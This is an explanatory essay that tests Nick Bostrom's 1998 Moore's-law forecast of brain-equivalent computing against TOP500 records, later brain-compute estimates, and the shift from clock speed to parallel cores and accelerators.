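# Bostrom's 1998 Moore's-law forecast of brain-equivalent hardware, and how computing power actually grew

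## What did the paper assume about hardware, and how did it reach its dates?

*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1997 and published in 1998, argues for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. Superintelligence here means an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Part of the argument is a hardware forecast. Bostrom estimated how many operations per second a human brain performs, then used Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement of computer chips, to project when the fastest computers would match it, starting from the fastest one of December 1997. His low estimate for the brain gave a date between 2004 and 2008, and his high estimate gave one between 2015 and 2024. All of those years have passed, so the forecast can now be compared with how computing power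 actually grew.

Bostrom (1997), a draft dated 10 December 1997 from his time at the London School of Economics, already has the same starting speed, the same two brain estimates and the same four years as the published paper. The paper appeared in 1998 in the *International Journal of Futures Studies*, and a philosophy journal reprinted it in 2006. Bostrom added postscripts in October 1998, August 2000, October 2005 and March 2008, in which he commented on new machines and on how to read the abstract but did not change the original dates.

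### Units

Bostrom measures computing power in operations per second (ops), often using teraops (Tops), or 10^12 ops. He never defines an operation. The usual measure of a computer's arithmetic speed is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with significant digits multiplied by a base raised to a power. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers.

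How much work a FLOP takes depends on its precision, the number of bits the computer uses for each number. Scientific computing mostly uses 64 bits, while AI mostly uses 16 or fewer. Hardware can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a target of 10^17 operations per second is much harder to reach at 64 bits than at 8. Bostrom gives no rule for choosing which precision to use.

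### Three readings of Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Moore's law in this original form describes component density and doesn't directly imply how fast a chip runs.

In the body of the paper, Bostrom uses "Moore's law" to mean the doubling of processor speed, which he puts at every eighteen months, with the latest data pointing to twelve. His first note proposes a third definition, based on the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Density and speed had risen together closely enough that there had been no need to distinguish them, but engineers might later find ways to raise computing power without shrinking transistors, and a law about density would miss that gain. In a postscript of August 2000, Bostrom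 discussed Blue Gene, which IBM was then developing to exceed 10^15 ops by running a great many processors in parallel, without making each one dramatically faster. He concluded that forecasters should track how much computing power a fixed sum, say 100 million dollars, would buy.

His calculation does not quite follow his note, because it repeatedly doubles the total speed of the world's fastest computer, while the law is about speed per dollar. The two give the same result only if the budget for the record machine stays roughly flat. If governments pay more for each new record holder, its speed will grow faster than the law predicts.

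The doubling time was also uncertain, so Bostrom did his calculations with both twelve and eighteen months. A thousandfold gain takes ten years at the faster rate and fifteen at the slower one. The faster rate was based on only a few years of recent data.

### Two estimates of the brain

The high estimate is a multiplication. Neurons signal to one another across junctions called synapses, and Bostrom counts the traffic:

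10^11 neurons × 5×10^3 synapses per neuron × 10^2 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5×10^17

Bostrom rounds the result to 10^17 ops, the upper threshold. This drops a factor of 2.5, which is more than one doubling and affects the dates.

Bostrom thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be far lower, because the multiplication assumes that no signal is redundant, whereas large pools of neurons often have to fire together to produce a signal that stands out from the brain's general noise. He considered raising the estimate because whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs. His figure implies time steps of ten milliseconds, and a simulation with one-millisecond steps would need ten times the computing power. He kept the estimate unchanged because he thought his other inputs were probably too high already.

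The low estimate, 10^14, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he began with the retina, nervous tissue whose function is well understood and which robot vision programs partly imitate. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina would take 10^6 × 10 × 100, or 10^9, instructions per second. Moravec estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times the retina's size, which gave 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

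Moravec used chess to check his whole-brain figure. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3×10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of that figure. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check adds little because there is no independent evidence for that fraction.

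Bostrom describes Moravec's method as finding the computing power of an average neuron and multiplying by the number of neurons. Moravec's article instead scales up from the retina by volume, which is how it reaches 10^14 instructions per second. The article gives the retina 100 million neurons, which works out to ten instructions per second for each neuron. Multiplying that by the brain's 10^11 neurons gives only 10^12, a speed that the fastest computer of 1997 had already passed.

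The low figure also depends on efficient software, because it allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, but he had in mind very efficient programs that imitate the combined behaviour of a thousand neurons at a time. Bostrom thought such shortcuts likely, and he saw no reason why the cortex should be less redundant than the retina. But he also noted that if engineers can learn the shortcuts only by first building a whole brain neuron by neuron, the lower threshold won't help them reach human-level AI, because they will already have built it.

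### How the estimates have aged

The most thorough later review is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which Joseph Carlsmith wrote in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. Both of Bostrom's figures fall within Carlsmith's range, with the higher one at the top.

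Carlsmith reaches his estimate by a similar multiplication with different inputs, and he differs from Bostrom mainly on how often neurons fire. Bostrom used 100 times a second. Carlsmith thinks that is much too high as an average, largely because firing uses energy. He cites a 2003 calculation that a mean rate of 1.8 per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and he settles on 0.1 to 1 per second. Using that rate in Bostrom's calculation, with his other inputs unchanged, lowers the result from 2.5×10^17 to between 2.5×10^14 and 2.5×10^15. Carlsmith's range still extends to 10^17 because he allows up to 100 FLOPs for each signal arriving at a synapse, to cover the chemistry of the synapse and the changes involved in learning. The upper threshold therefore remains defensible, though for reasons Bostrom did not give.

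Carlsmith puts less weight on estimates like Moravec's because it is unclear how many FLOP/s a full imitation of the retina would take, and because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest higher numbers, but he treats these as even weaker evidence.

He also warns that the older estimates use different units. Bostrom's product is strictly in bits per second, and Bostrom counts each bit as an operation. In a 1996 estimate that Carlsmith quotes, Robert Freitas put the brain at about 10^14 bits per second, divided by 64 because the largest supercomputers used 64-bit words, and got roughly one teraflop. Dividing Bostrom's unrounded figure by 64 would reduce it to about 4×10^15.

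Other estimates are higher, mostly because they include more biology. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom considered Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate 10,000 neurons in fine detail on a 22.8-teraflop computer. He estimated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2×10^19 ops. Using the 10^11 neurons of his original paper would give a figure ten times higher. Three years later, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a roadmap for whole brain emulation at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of interacting neuron populations, through 10^18 for a network of individual spiking neurons, to 10^43 for tracking single molecules. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, it is still an open question which of these levels a faithful copy needs.

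Recent work that uses a single number tends to choose one between Bostrom's two. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) both start from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and gives the range in the literature as 10^15 to 10^17. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) is an outlier, at 8.6×10^16 to 1.72×10^18 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. It assumes that neurons fire at their physical maximum of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, which largely explains the high estimate.

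### From operations to dates

Bostrom took the fastest computer of December 1997 to run at 1.5 Tops. He does not show how he got from there to his four years, so the working here is a reconstruction. The natural formula is:

date = December 1997 + doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ 1.5×10^12)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the starting speed and the threshold.

| Threshold (ops) | Doublings needed | Date at 12 months per doubling | Date at 18 months per doubling | Dates Bostrom printed |
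|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.06 | about the start of 2004 | early 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 (rounded) | 16.02 | about the start of 2014 | about the start of 2022 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5×10^17 (unrounded) | 17.35 | spring 2015 | about the start of 2024 | 2015 and 2024 |

Bostrom's dates for the upper threshold, 2015 and 2024, match the unrounded product, while the rounded figure of 10^17 gives dates that differ by a year or two. He seems to have rounded the figure in the text but used the full value in his calculation. Anyone who compares machines with 10^17 is therefore using a lower threshold than the one that produced those dates.

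The one remaining mismatch is 2008, for which the formula gives 2007. Counting only whole doublings would explain it. Six doublings take 1.5 Tops to 96 Tops, just short of 100, so a seventh is needed, and seven doublings end in December 2004 or mid-2008, depending on the doubling time. The unrounded upper figure needs eighteen, which end in December 2015 or December 2024. These dates match all four printed years. This is a guess about how he worked, but the rounded figure of 10^17 would not give the printed years under the same rule, because it needs seventeen doublings, which end in December 2014 or mid-2023.

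Bostrom points out in a note that a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves a date by only 3.3 doublings, or about three to five years. Carlsmith's lower firing rates would make the upper dates roughly seven to fifteen years earlier. Assuming a doubling time of eighteen months instead of twelve makes the lower date about three years later and the upper one eight or nine years later, because the error from a wrong growth rate increases over time.

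Bostrom made a first check himself in October 1998, using a 10 Tops machine that the US Department of Energy had ordered for 2000. He judged this to be in line with Moore's law or slightly ahead. The formula gives a date of late 2000 for 10 Tops at the faster rate and around the start of 2002 at the slower one.

### The limits Bostrom put on the forecast

Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or past 2012. For later periods, he wrote, a forecaster has to ask directly what is physically feasible, but feasibility studies cannot show when something will happen. Both of his dates for the upper threshold fall after 2012, so by his own standard, the law fully supported only his dates for the lower threshold. For the upper threshold, he could say only that he saw no direct reason for the trend to stop.

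He also expected the silicon technology of the day to reach its physical limit in about 2007, within the range of dates for the lower threshold. He was not much worried by this, because the trend had already continued through the moves from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he listed several candidates for the next step. Bostrom noted that progress could also slow once spending levelled off, as he thought it eventually must. A modern chip factory cost over $2 billion and the industry spent $20 to $30 billion a year on research and development, and both sums had been growing.

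The dates are for the world's best experimental supercomputers. Researchers working on general AI might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines of the same speed, depending on funding. With the full ten-year delay, they would have hardware at the lower threshold between 2014 and 2018, and at the upper one between 2025 and 2034. Moravec argued that nobody would tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one human when millions of humans were available for less. He therefore based his own forecast on machines costing about $1,000, which he expected to match the brain in the 2020s.

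These years are estimates of when computers would be fast enough, not of when superintelligence would arrive, which would also require software. For the software, Bostrom looked to neuroscience. He estimated that researchers might understand the brain's basic principles well enough by about 2012, but called this "a wild guess". Some readers took the paper as a prediction because of its phrase about the first third of the century, and he corrected them in March 2008. He explained that he had outlined the case for superintelligence in that period without denying that there was a case against it. All things considered, he gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

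## When did supercomputers reach the speed and memory the paper asked for?

The fastest supercomputer passed the lower threshold in the first half of 2005 and the upper one, rounded to 10^17, in 2018. Both dates fall inside the ranges Bostrom gave. The dates come from TOP500, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November since 1993. TOP500 ranks machines by their sustained speed on Linpack, a benchmark in which a computer solves a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. It also lists each machine's peak speed, the theoretical maximum of its hardware.

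The table gives the first list on which each machine had the speed shown. It leaves out record holders that passed no relevant threshold, such as El Capitan, the American machine that held first place until June 2026.

| Machine | List | Sustained (FLOP/s) | Peak (FLOP/s) | What it passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | November 1997 | 1.34×10^12 | 1.83×10^12 | (starting point) |
| Blue Gene/L | June 2005 | 1.37×10^14 | 1.84×10^14 | lower threshold |
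| Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1.03×10^15 | 1.38×10^15 | 10^15 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | 9.30×10^16 | 1.25×10^17 | 10^17, at peak only |
| Summit | June 2018 | 1.22×10^17 | 1.88×10^17 | 10^17 |
| Fugaku | June 2020 | 4.16×10^17 | about 5.1×10^17 | unrounded upper figure, 2.5×10^17 |
| Frontier | June 2022 | 1.10×10^18 | 1.69×10^18 | 10^18 |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 2.20×10^18 | 2.74×10^18 | 2×10^18 |

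ASCI Red, an Intel machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, was the fastest computer when Bostrom wrote. He put the record at 1.5 Tops, which is between the sustained and peak speeds on TOP500's *ASCI Red* page. Starting from either of those speeds would move his forecast dates by at most five months.

### The crossings against the forecast

IBM built Blue Gene/L for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. According to TOP500's June 2005 list, the machine had doubled in size over the previous six months. Its peak speed at half the size would have been about 9.2×10^13, so it passed 10^14 between the previous list and this one on either measure of speed. The formula reconstructed earlier gives the start of 2004 for a doubling time of twelve months and early 2007 for eighteen, and the actual date is about midway between them. On TOP500's November 2005 list,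 Blue Gene/L was still the only computer with a sustained speed above 10^14.

The date for the upper threshold depends on the choice of speed and on Bostrom's rounding. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a peak above 10^17 when it entered TOP500's list for June 2016, but its sustained speed was 7% short. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first machine to sustain more than 10^17, on TOP500's list for *June 2018*. Even at peak, Summit did not reach 2.5×10^17, the unrounded product behind his printed dates. Japan's Fugaku did in June 2020, with a Linpack score of 4.16×10^17 in TOP500's announcement of that month (2020). (Its peak in the table is an estimate, scaled down from the completed machine because the first run used only 152,064 of 158,976 nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer.)

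The upper threshold has three possible dates, 2016, 2018 and 2020, all between 2015 and 2024. The 2018 date also falls within the range of 2014 to 2022 that the formula gives for exactly 10^17.

Bostrom considered multiplying his upper estimate by ten to capture the precise timing of signals. Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, reached the rounded result, 10^18, on TOP500's June 2022 list. LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, kept first place on the November 2026 list. Its sustained speed is below the unrounded result, 2.5×10^18, but its peak speed is above it. The formula gives a date between mid-2018 and the end of 2028 for reaching the unrounded speed, so it is not yet overdue.

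These are the latest possible dates, because TOP500 ranks only the machines whose owners submit results. When Frontier took first place, insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) noted that by many accounts China already had two machines of that class, one of which had been running for more than a year. That would move the 10^18 date to 2021 or earlier. Cozma's *TOP500 at ISC'26* (2026) pointed out that LineShine was the first Chinese submission in nine years. Most of the clusters owned by AI companies are also missing from the list.

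### How fast the record grew

The average doubling time for any period follows from the sustained speeds at its two ends.

| Period | Growth in record speed | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1997 to June 2008 | 767-fold | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| June 2008 to June 2018 | 119-fold | 6.9 | 17.4 |
| June 2018 to June 2026 | 18-fold | 4.2 | 23.0 |
| November 1997 to June 2018 | 91,000-fold | 16.5 | 15.0 |
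| November 1997 to June 2026 | 1.6-million-fold | 20.6 | 16.6 |

Until 2008, the record supercomputer speed doubled in little more than twelve months, the faster of Bostrom's two assumed rates. Over the next decade the doubling time was close to his slower rate of eighteen months, and since 2018 it has been longer than that. The average up to Summit was fifteen months, halfway between his two assumptions, which is why the record reached 10^17 near the middle of the forecast range of dates.

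Records come in jumps, so these averages depend on where a period begins and ends. Summit beat TaihuLight by only 31% after two years, but two years later Fugaku more than tripled Summit's first score. The slowdown also appears with other dates. If Fugaku is the dividing point instead of Summit, the doubling time is 16.6 months from 2008 to 2020 and 30 months afterwards. The record doubled once in the four years from Frontier to LineShine.

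Most of this slowdown came too late to affect the forecast. Because of the lead supercomputers built up before 2008, LineShine is almost three times as fast as eighteen-month doubling from 1.5 Tops would predict for June 2026. Twelve-month doubling would have produced a machine about 260 times as fast as LineShine. If the record keeps doubling every 23 months, it will fall behind the eighteen-month projection in about 2036.

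### Bostrom's own progress checks

In August 2000 Bostrom wrote that hardware seemed to be moving "somewhat faster than expected". He cited IBM's plan to have Blue Gene, a 10^15-ops machine, ready around 2005. His formula puts that speed later, between spring 2007 and the start of 2012.

IBM did not keep to that schedule. Blue Gene/L ran at 2.8×10^14 operations per second at the end of 2005, and the best Blue Gene on TOP500's list for *June 2008* was still at 4.8×10^14. The first machine on the list to exceed 10^15 was Roadrunner, which appeared that same month. IBM had built it to a different design for Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, and it passed 10^15 on 26 May 2008, according to the laboratory's *Roadrunner* page. This was three years later than Bostrom expected in 2000 but well within the range his original method gives, so the trend had been a better guide than IBM's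 plan.

Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, again put the brain's requirement at 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second (100 million to 100 billion MIPS, or million instructions per second). Using what he called a conservative doubling time of two years, he wrote that supercomputers would reach the upper figure before 2019. He does not state his starting point, but of the machines he mentions, only the Blue Gene planned for 2005 fits. Going from its 10^15 operations per second to 10^17 takes 6.6 doublings, or a little over thirteen years, which ends in 2018. The fastest computer in 2000 ran at about 10^13 by his figures, and starting there would have given about 2027.

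Summit sustained 10^17 operations per second in June 2018, so the essay's date for the upper threshold was right, though both of the assumptions behind it were wrong. The first machine to reach 10^15 came three years later than forecast. With the forecast's two-year doubling time, that delay would have pushed 10^17 back to late 2021. But speeds then doubled every seventeen months, which made up for the delay.

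Bostrom's check of 30 October 2005 has held up better. He reported that Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6×10^14 ops, exceeding Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing speed. The November list put the machine's speed slightly higher, at 2.8×10^14.

In the same postscript, Bostrom estimates that simulating a whole brain at Blue Brain's level of detail would take 2×10^19 ops. That is about ten times too low for the 10^11 neurons in his original paper, which would require 2.3×10^20. He may have counted only the neocortex, the part of the brain Blue Brain set out to model. The 22.8 teraflops he scaled up from was also probably a peak speed, since TOP500's June 2005 list includes a Blue Gene at the project's university with a peak of 22.9 teraflops and a sustained speed of 18.2 teraflops.

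In 2005 Bostrom put his total five orders of magnitude above the record. LineShine's sustained speed is about a ninth of 2×10^19 and a hundredth of 2.3×10^20. If a faithful copy of the brain needs the biological detail those figures assume, no machine on the list is fast enough in 64-bit arithmetic.

### Memory

Simulating a brain also takes memory, but Bostrom argued that memory would not be the bottleneck, because the ratio of memory to speed had stayed at about one byte per ops throughout the history of computers. At that ratio, a machine at the upper threshold would have 10^17 bytes. The brain would need far less, 5×10^14 bytes, because he counted 5×10^14 synapses and thought one byte per synapse was a reasonable estimate.

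Supercomputers did not keep to the ratio of one byte of memory per FLOP/s. Each of Summit's 4,608 nodes has 512 GiB of ordinary memory and 96 GiB of faster memory next to its graphics chips, according to WikiChip Fuse's *ORNL's 200-petaFLOPS Summit Supercomputer Has Arrived, To Become World's Fastest*. (A GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes.) The total is 3.0×10^15 bytes, or about one byte for every 40 FLOP/s of its first Linpack score. TaihuLight had 1.3×10^15 bytes, or one for every 71 FLOP/s. (The reference page *Sunway TaihuLight* misprints its memory figure in gigabytes instead of terabytes.) LineShine has 32 GB of fast memory in each processor package, as Cozma reports. Its 45,360 processors therefore have about 1.45×10^15 bytes, or one for every 1,500 FLOP/s. Any memory outside the packages would improve the ratio, but LineShine would need a total of 1,500 times its in-package memory to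 reach one byte per FLOP/s.

Bostrom's conclusion still holds because his rule left so much room to spare. All three machines can hold one byte for each of 5×10^14 synapses. Summit has room for six bytes per synapse, TaihuLight for 2.6 and LineShine for at least 2.9. But the margin is thin, because Bostrom said only that a synapse probably stores less than 100 bytes. At 100 bytes per synapse, the brain would need 5×10^16 bytes, about seventeen times Summit's memory. Between one and 100 bytes per synapse, memory rather than speed could determine whether a machine is big enough.

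Even on Bostrom's assumption of one byte of memory per ops, a machine at the lower threshold of 10^14 ops could store only a fifth of the synapses. He expected software that could imitate a thousand neurons at a time to also cut the memory requirement at least tenfold, which would be enough. The 2005 crossing therefore depends on efficient software for both speed and storage.

### Which speed counts

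The choice between peak and sustained speed makes little difference. The machines in the first table sustained 65% to 81% of their peak on Linpack, so their peak speeds were less than double their sustained speeds. The choice shifts the date for reaching 10^17 by two years only because TaihuLight's sustained speed fell just short and the next record came two years later.

Precision matters more, because a brain simulation may not need 64 bits. Los Alamos ran PetaVision, a model of the human visual system, on Roadrunner in 2008, and *Los Alamos Supercomputer Remains Fastest in World* (2008) notes that the program needed only single precision (32 bits). Speeds are much higher in still shorter formats. WikiChip Fuse puts Summit's peak for AI arithmetic at 3.5×10^18 FLOP/s. Summit therefore exceeded even the unrounded upper threshold two years before Fugaku did so at 64 bits. The Japanese research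 institute RIKEN (2020) reported that Fugaku itself scored 1.4×10^18 in 2020 on a version of Linpack that allows shorter formats. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), El Capitan leads on the current version of that test with 1.67×10^19, which is not far below Bostrom's Blue Brain figure. LineShine comes fourth, with 7.9×10^18.

A different benchmark can move the result just as far in the other direction. Linpack suits supercomputers because the processor can do many calculations with each number it fetches from memory. TOP500 also publishes results for HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient), a benchmark that depends much more on moving data. LineShine holds that record too, but TOP500's *HPCG* list (2026) gives it only 2.2×10^16 FLOP/s, 1% of its Linpack speed, so no machine has reached 10^17 FLOP/s on HPCG. El Capitan and Frontier also reach about 1% of their Linpack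 speeds, and Fugaku nearly 4%.

HPCG is arguably relevant to Bostrom's upper estimate, which assumes that the computer simulates every neuron individually, with 5×10^16 signals crossing synapses each second. For each signal, the computer has to look up the strength of a synapse and do very little arithmetic with it, which is more like HPCG than Linpack. But Bostrom's starting speed was close to a Linpack score, and it would be unfair to start the projection on one benchmark and finish it on a harder one. If ASCI Red had also managed only 1% of its Linpack speed on HPCG, his method would have predicted an HPCG speed of 10^17 between 2020 and 2031. The HPCG record has grown only from 1.34×10^16 to 2.2×10^16 since June 2020, and at that pace it would not reach 10^17 until the 2040s.

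This is less of an obstacle if Bostrom's calculation uses Carlsmith's firing rates. The result is then at most 2.5×10^15 operations per second, and TOP500 already listed Summit at 2.9×10^15 floating-point operations per second on the HPCG benchmark in 2020.

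## What kept computing power growing after processors stopped getting much faster?

Engineers kept total computing power growing mainly by making computers do more calculations at the same time. Until the early 2000s, they also made each processor much faster every year, but then heat limited further speedups. Since then, most of the growth has come from adding cores, the parts of a chip that each run their own stream of instructions, and from having each core do more arithmetic in each clock cycle.

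### Why clock speeds stalled

A processor's clock speed, or frequency, is the number of ticks (cycles) per second at which it works. Switching a transistor takes energy, so a faster clock uses more power and produces more heat. The computer architect John Hennessy (2020) gives the relationship as:

power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues described a way to shrink transistors without making chips hotter, now known as Dennard scaling. González (2018), in *Trends in Processor Architecture*, works through one generation of it, which normally took two years. Manufacturers make every dimension of a transistor 30% smaller, so twice as many fit in the same area. They also lower the voltage by 30%. The smaller transistors switch in 30% less time, which allows a 43% faster clock, and their capacitance (the charge they hold per volt) falls by 30%. Each transistor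 then uses 0.7 (capacitance) × 0.7² (voltage squared) × 1.43 (clock speed), or about 0.49, of its former power. With twice as many transistors, the whole chip uses about the same power as before.

In practice, voltage fell by only about 15% per generation. If everything else follows Dennard's rule, a chip's power then rises by about 45% per generation, or fortyfold in twenty years. González reports that the power of real microprocessors rose about a hundredfold over the 1980s and 1990s. Clock speeds were part of the reason. According to *A Retrospective Recount of Computer Architecture Research* (2019), the industry raised them faster than Dennard's rule allowed between 1995 and 2005, which increased power. In the early 1990s chips already produced more heat per unit of area than the coil of a kitchen hot plate, and heat per unit of area kept rising for about ten more years.

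Designers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor switches on at its threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the operating voltage if the transistor is to stay fast. But a transistor with a very low threshold leaks current even when it is off. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) attributes the end of Dennard scaling, around 2006, to these two effects, which set a minimum power for each transistor. In practice they limited clock speeds to around 4 GHz. Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004.

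John Hennessy and David Patterson chart the slowing growth of processor performance in *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), a chapter of their textbook on computer architecture. They measure performance with SPEC, a set of standard test programs.

| Period | Growth in processor performance per year | Doubling time at that rate | Growth in clock speed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
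| 1978 to 1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | under 15% |
| 1986 to 2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | almost 40% |
| 2003 to 2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | under 2% |
| 2011 to 2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | under 2% |
| from 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years | under 2% |

At these rates, a processor of 2018 was at most about 110 times as fast as one of 1997. Doubling every eighteen months would have made it 16,000 times as fast. Even the figure of 110 overstates a single core's gain, because some of the later results relied on software that spread the work over several cores. Neil Thompson (2020) of MIT made a similar comparison for clock speed, which rose from 25 MHz in 1985 to 3 GHz in 2002. If that trend had continued, clock speed would have reached about 270 GHz by 2018, when chips had six cores at 4 GHz.

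Bostrom put silicon's physical limit at about 2007, and close to that date smaller transistors stopped bringing extra speed. The limit he discussed was how finely manufacturers could print circuits, and he hoped that improved optical methods would get line widths down to 0.13 micrometres. The first Nvidia data-centre chips, from 2006 and 2007, already used a 90-nanometre (0.09-micrometre) process, and manufacturers have kept shrinking transistors since. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) describes how manufacturers used the additional transistors to put several cores on one chip.

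### From ASCI Red to LineShine

ASCI Red, the record holder when Bostrom wrote, had 9,152 processors running at 200 MHz in 1997, according to TOP500. Its owners installed 333 MHz processors only later, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. LineShine, the record holder of 2026, runs at 1.55 GHz. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) puts its core count at 13,789,440. Jack Dongarra, who created the Linpack benchmark, gives a slightly lower total in his *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), but his own figures of 22,680 nodes with 608 cores each multiply to Xinhua's number.

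LineShine's sustained speed is 1.64 million times ASCI Red's. That gain is the product of three factors:

| | ASCI Red (1997) | LineShine (2026) | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 200 MHz | 1.55 GHz | 7.75× | 3.0 |
| Cores | 9,152 | 13,789,440 | 1,507× | 10.6 |
| Sustained FLOPs per core per cycle | 0.73 | 103 | 141× | 7.1 |
| Total | 1.34×10^12 FLOP/s | 2.20×10^18 FLOP/s | 1.64 million× | 20.6 |

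Clock speed accounts for only three of the twenty or so doublings, and LineShine's clock is about half as fast as that of a 2002 desktop chip. A slow clock is sensible for a machine with so many cores because a higher clock speed usually needs a higher voltage, which makes power use rise faster than speed. Many slow cores can therefore do more work per watt than a few fast ones.

The extra cores are mostly inside the processors. LineShine has 45,360 processors, about five times as many as ASCI Red, but each has 304 cores, while ASCI Red's had one. If "processor" means the whole package that plugs into the circuit board, its sustained speed rose about 330,000-fold between the two machines. That is one doubling every 18.7 months, very close to the slower of Bostrom's two rates. But the package has changed a great deal, since LineShine's contains two separate pieces of silicon and uses 690 watts.

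Most of the gain per core comes from wider arithmetic circuits. *TFLOPS performance*, a technical account of ASCI Red, puts each processor's peak at 200 million floating-point operations per second, or one per cycle. Dongarra puts the peak of LineShine's processor at 60.3 trillion operations per second, which works out to 128 per core per cycle. The rest of the gain comes from efficiency on Linpack, which rose from 73% of peak on ASCI Red to 80% on LineShine.

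The split between the number of cores and the work per core would be different for other machines, because "core" has no standard definition. Most of the 11.34 million cores that TOP500 counts in El Capitan, for example, are compute units on its graphics chips, which work differently from ordinary processor cores.

### How accelerators gain speed

An ordinary processor core devotes much of its area to running a single stream of instructions quickly. It predicts which way a program will branch, runs instructions out of order and keeps copies of data in fast memory close by. These features have diminishing returns. González cites Fred Pollack's rule of thumb that a processor's performance grows with the square root of its area. A core with four times the area is therefore only about twice as fast, while four small cores in the same space can do four times the work of one if the task can be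 divided.

Graphics processors (GPUs) take this further. They have thousands of simple arithmetic units arranged in groups, and the units in a group apply the same instruction to different data. A fetch from main memory can take 200 cycles, while a multiplication may take only four, according to *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research*, a report from Berkeley. An ordinary core tries to avoid this wait by keeping data nearby, whereas a GPU has so many tasks in progress that it can usually work on some while others wait.

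In 2017 Nvidia added circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that each of these Tensor Cores multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third in every cycle. That is 64 multiplications and 64 additions, compared with one of each for an ordinary unit on the GPU. Shorter number formats also improve performance, because their circuits are smaller and each number needs less memory. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed of the matrix circuits. But going from 32 to 64 bits cuts speed by a factor of sixteen or more, because AI rarely needs 64-bit arithmetic and Nvidia gives it little space on the chip.

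Google's TPU is even more specialised. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Patterson, 2023) traces it to a 2013 calculation that if 100 million people each spoke to their phones for three minutes a day, Google would need to double its data centres to process the speech on ordinary processors. The first TPU had one large matrix multiplier, used numbers with fewer bits, and left out the branch prediction and caches found in ordinary processors, which freed space for memory on the chip. Google reported about ten times the performance per watt on machine learning.

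LineShine has no separate accelerators, but it uses the same idea. Dongarra explains that each of its cores contains a matrix unit. In each cycle, the unit can multiply eight numbers by each of eight others and add the 64 products to running totals. These 64 multiplications and 64 additions give the peak of 128 operations. The main difference from an Nvidia chip is that LineShine's designers kept 64-bit arithmetic fast, so its 16-bit peak is only four times its 64-bit peak.

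### How fast GPUs improved

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each measure of performance. Peak speed doubled every 1.43 years (17 months) for 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years (20 months) for 32-bit numbers. For 64-bit numbers, the doubling time was 2.05 years on chips with many 64-bit units and 3.79 years on chips with few. Only the 16-bit trend was faster than Bostrom's slower rate, a doubling every eighteen months, and none was close to his faster rate, a doubling every twelve months.

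The 16-bit trend also includes some gains that Nvidia cannot repeat. Its early GPUs had no 16-bit circuits, so the study uses their 32-bit speed instead. The introduction of 16-bit hardware in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017 raised speed roughly tenfold, which accounts for more than three of the twelve or thirteen doublings in the whole period. Huang's law, Nvidia's own version of the trend, also counts the later moves to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers and shows nearly twice the growth the study found. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that number formats can keep getting shorter at this rate.

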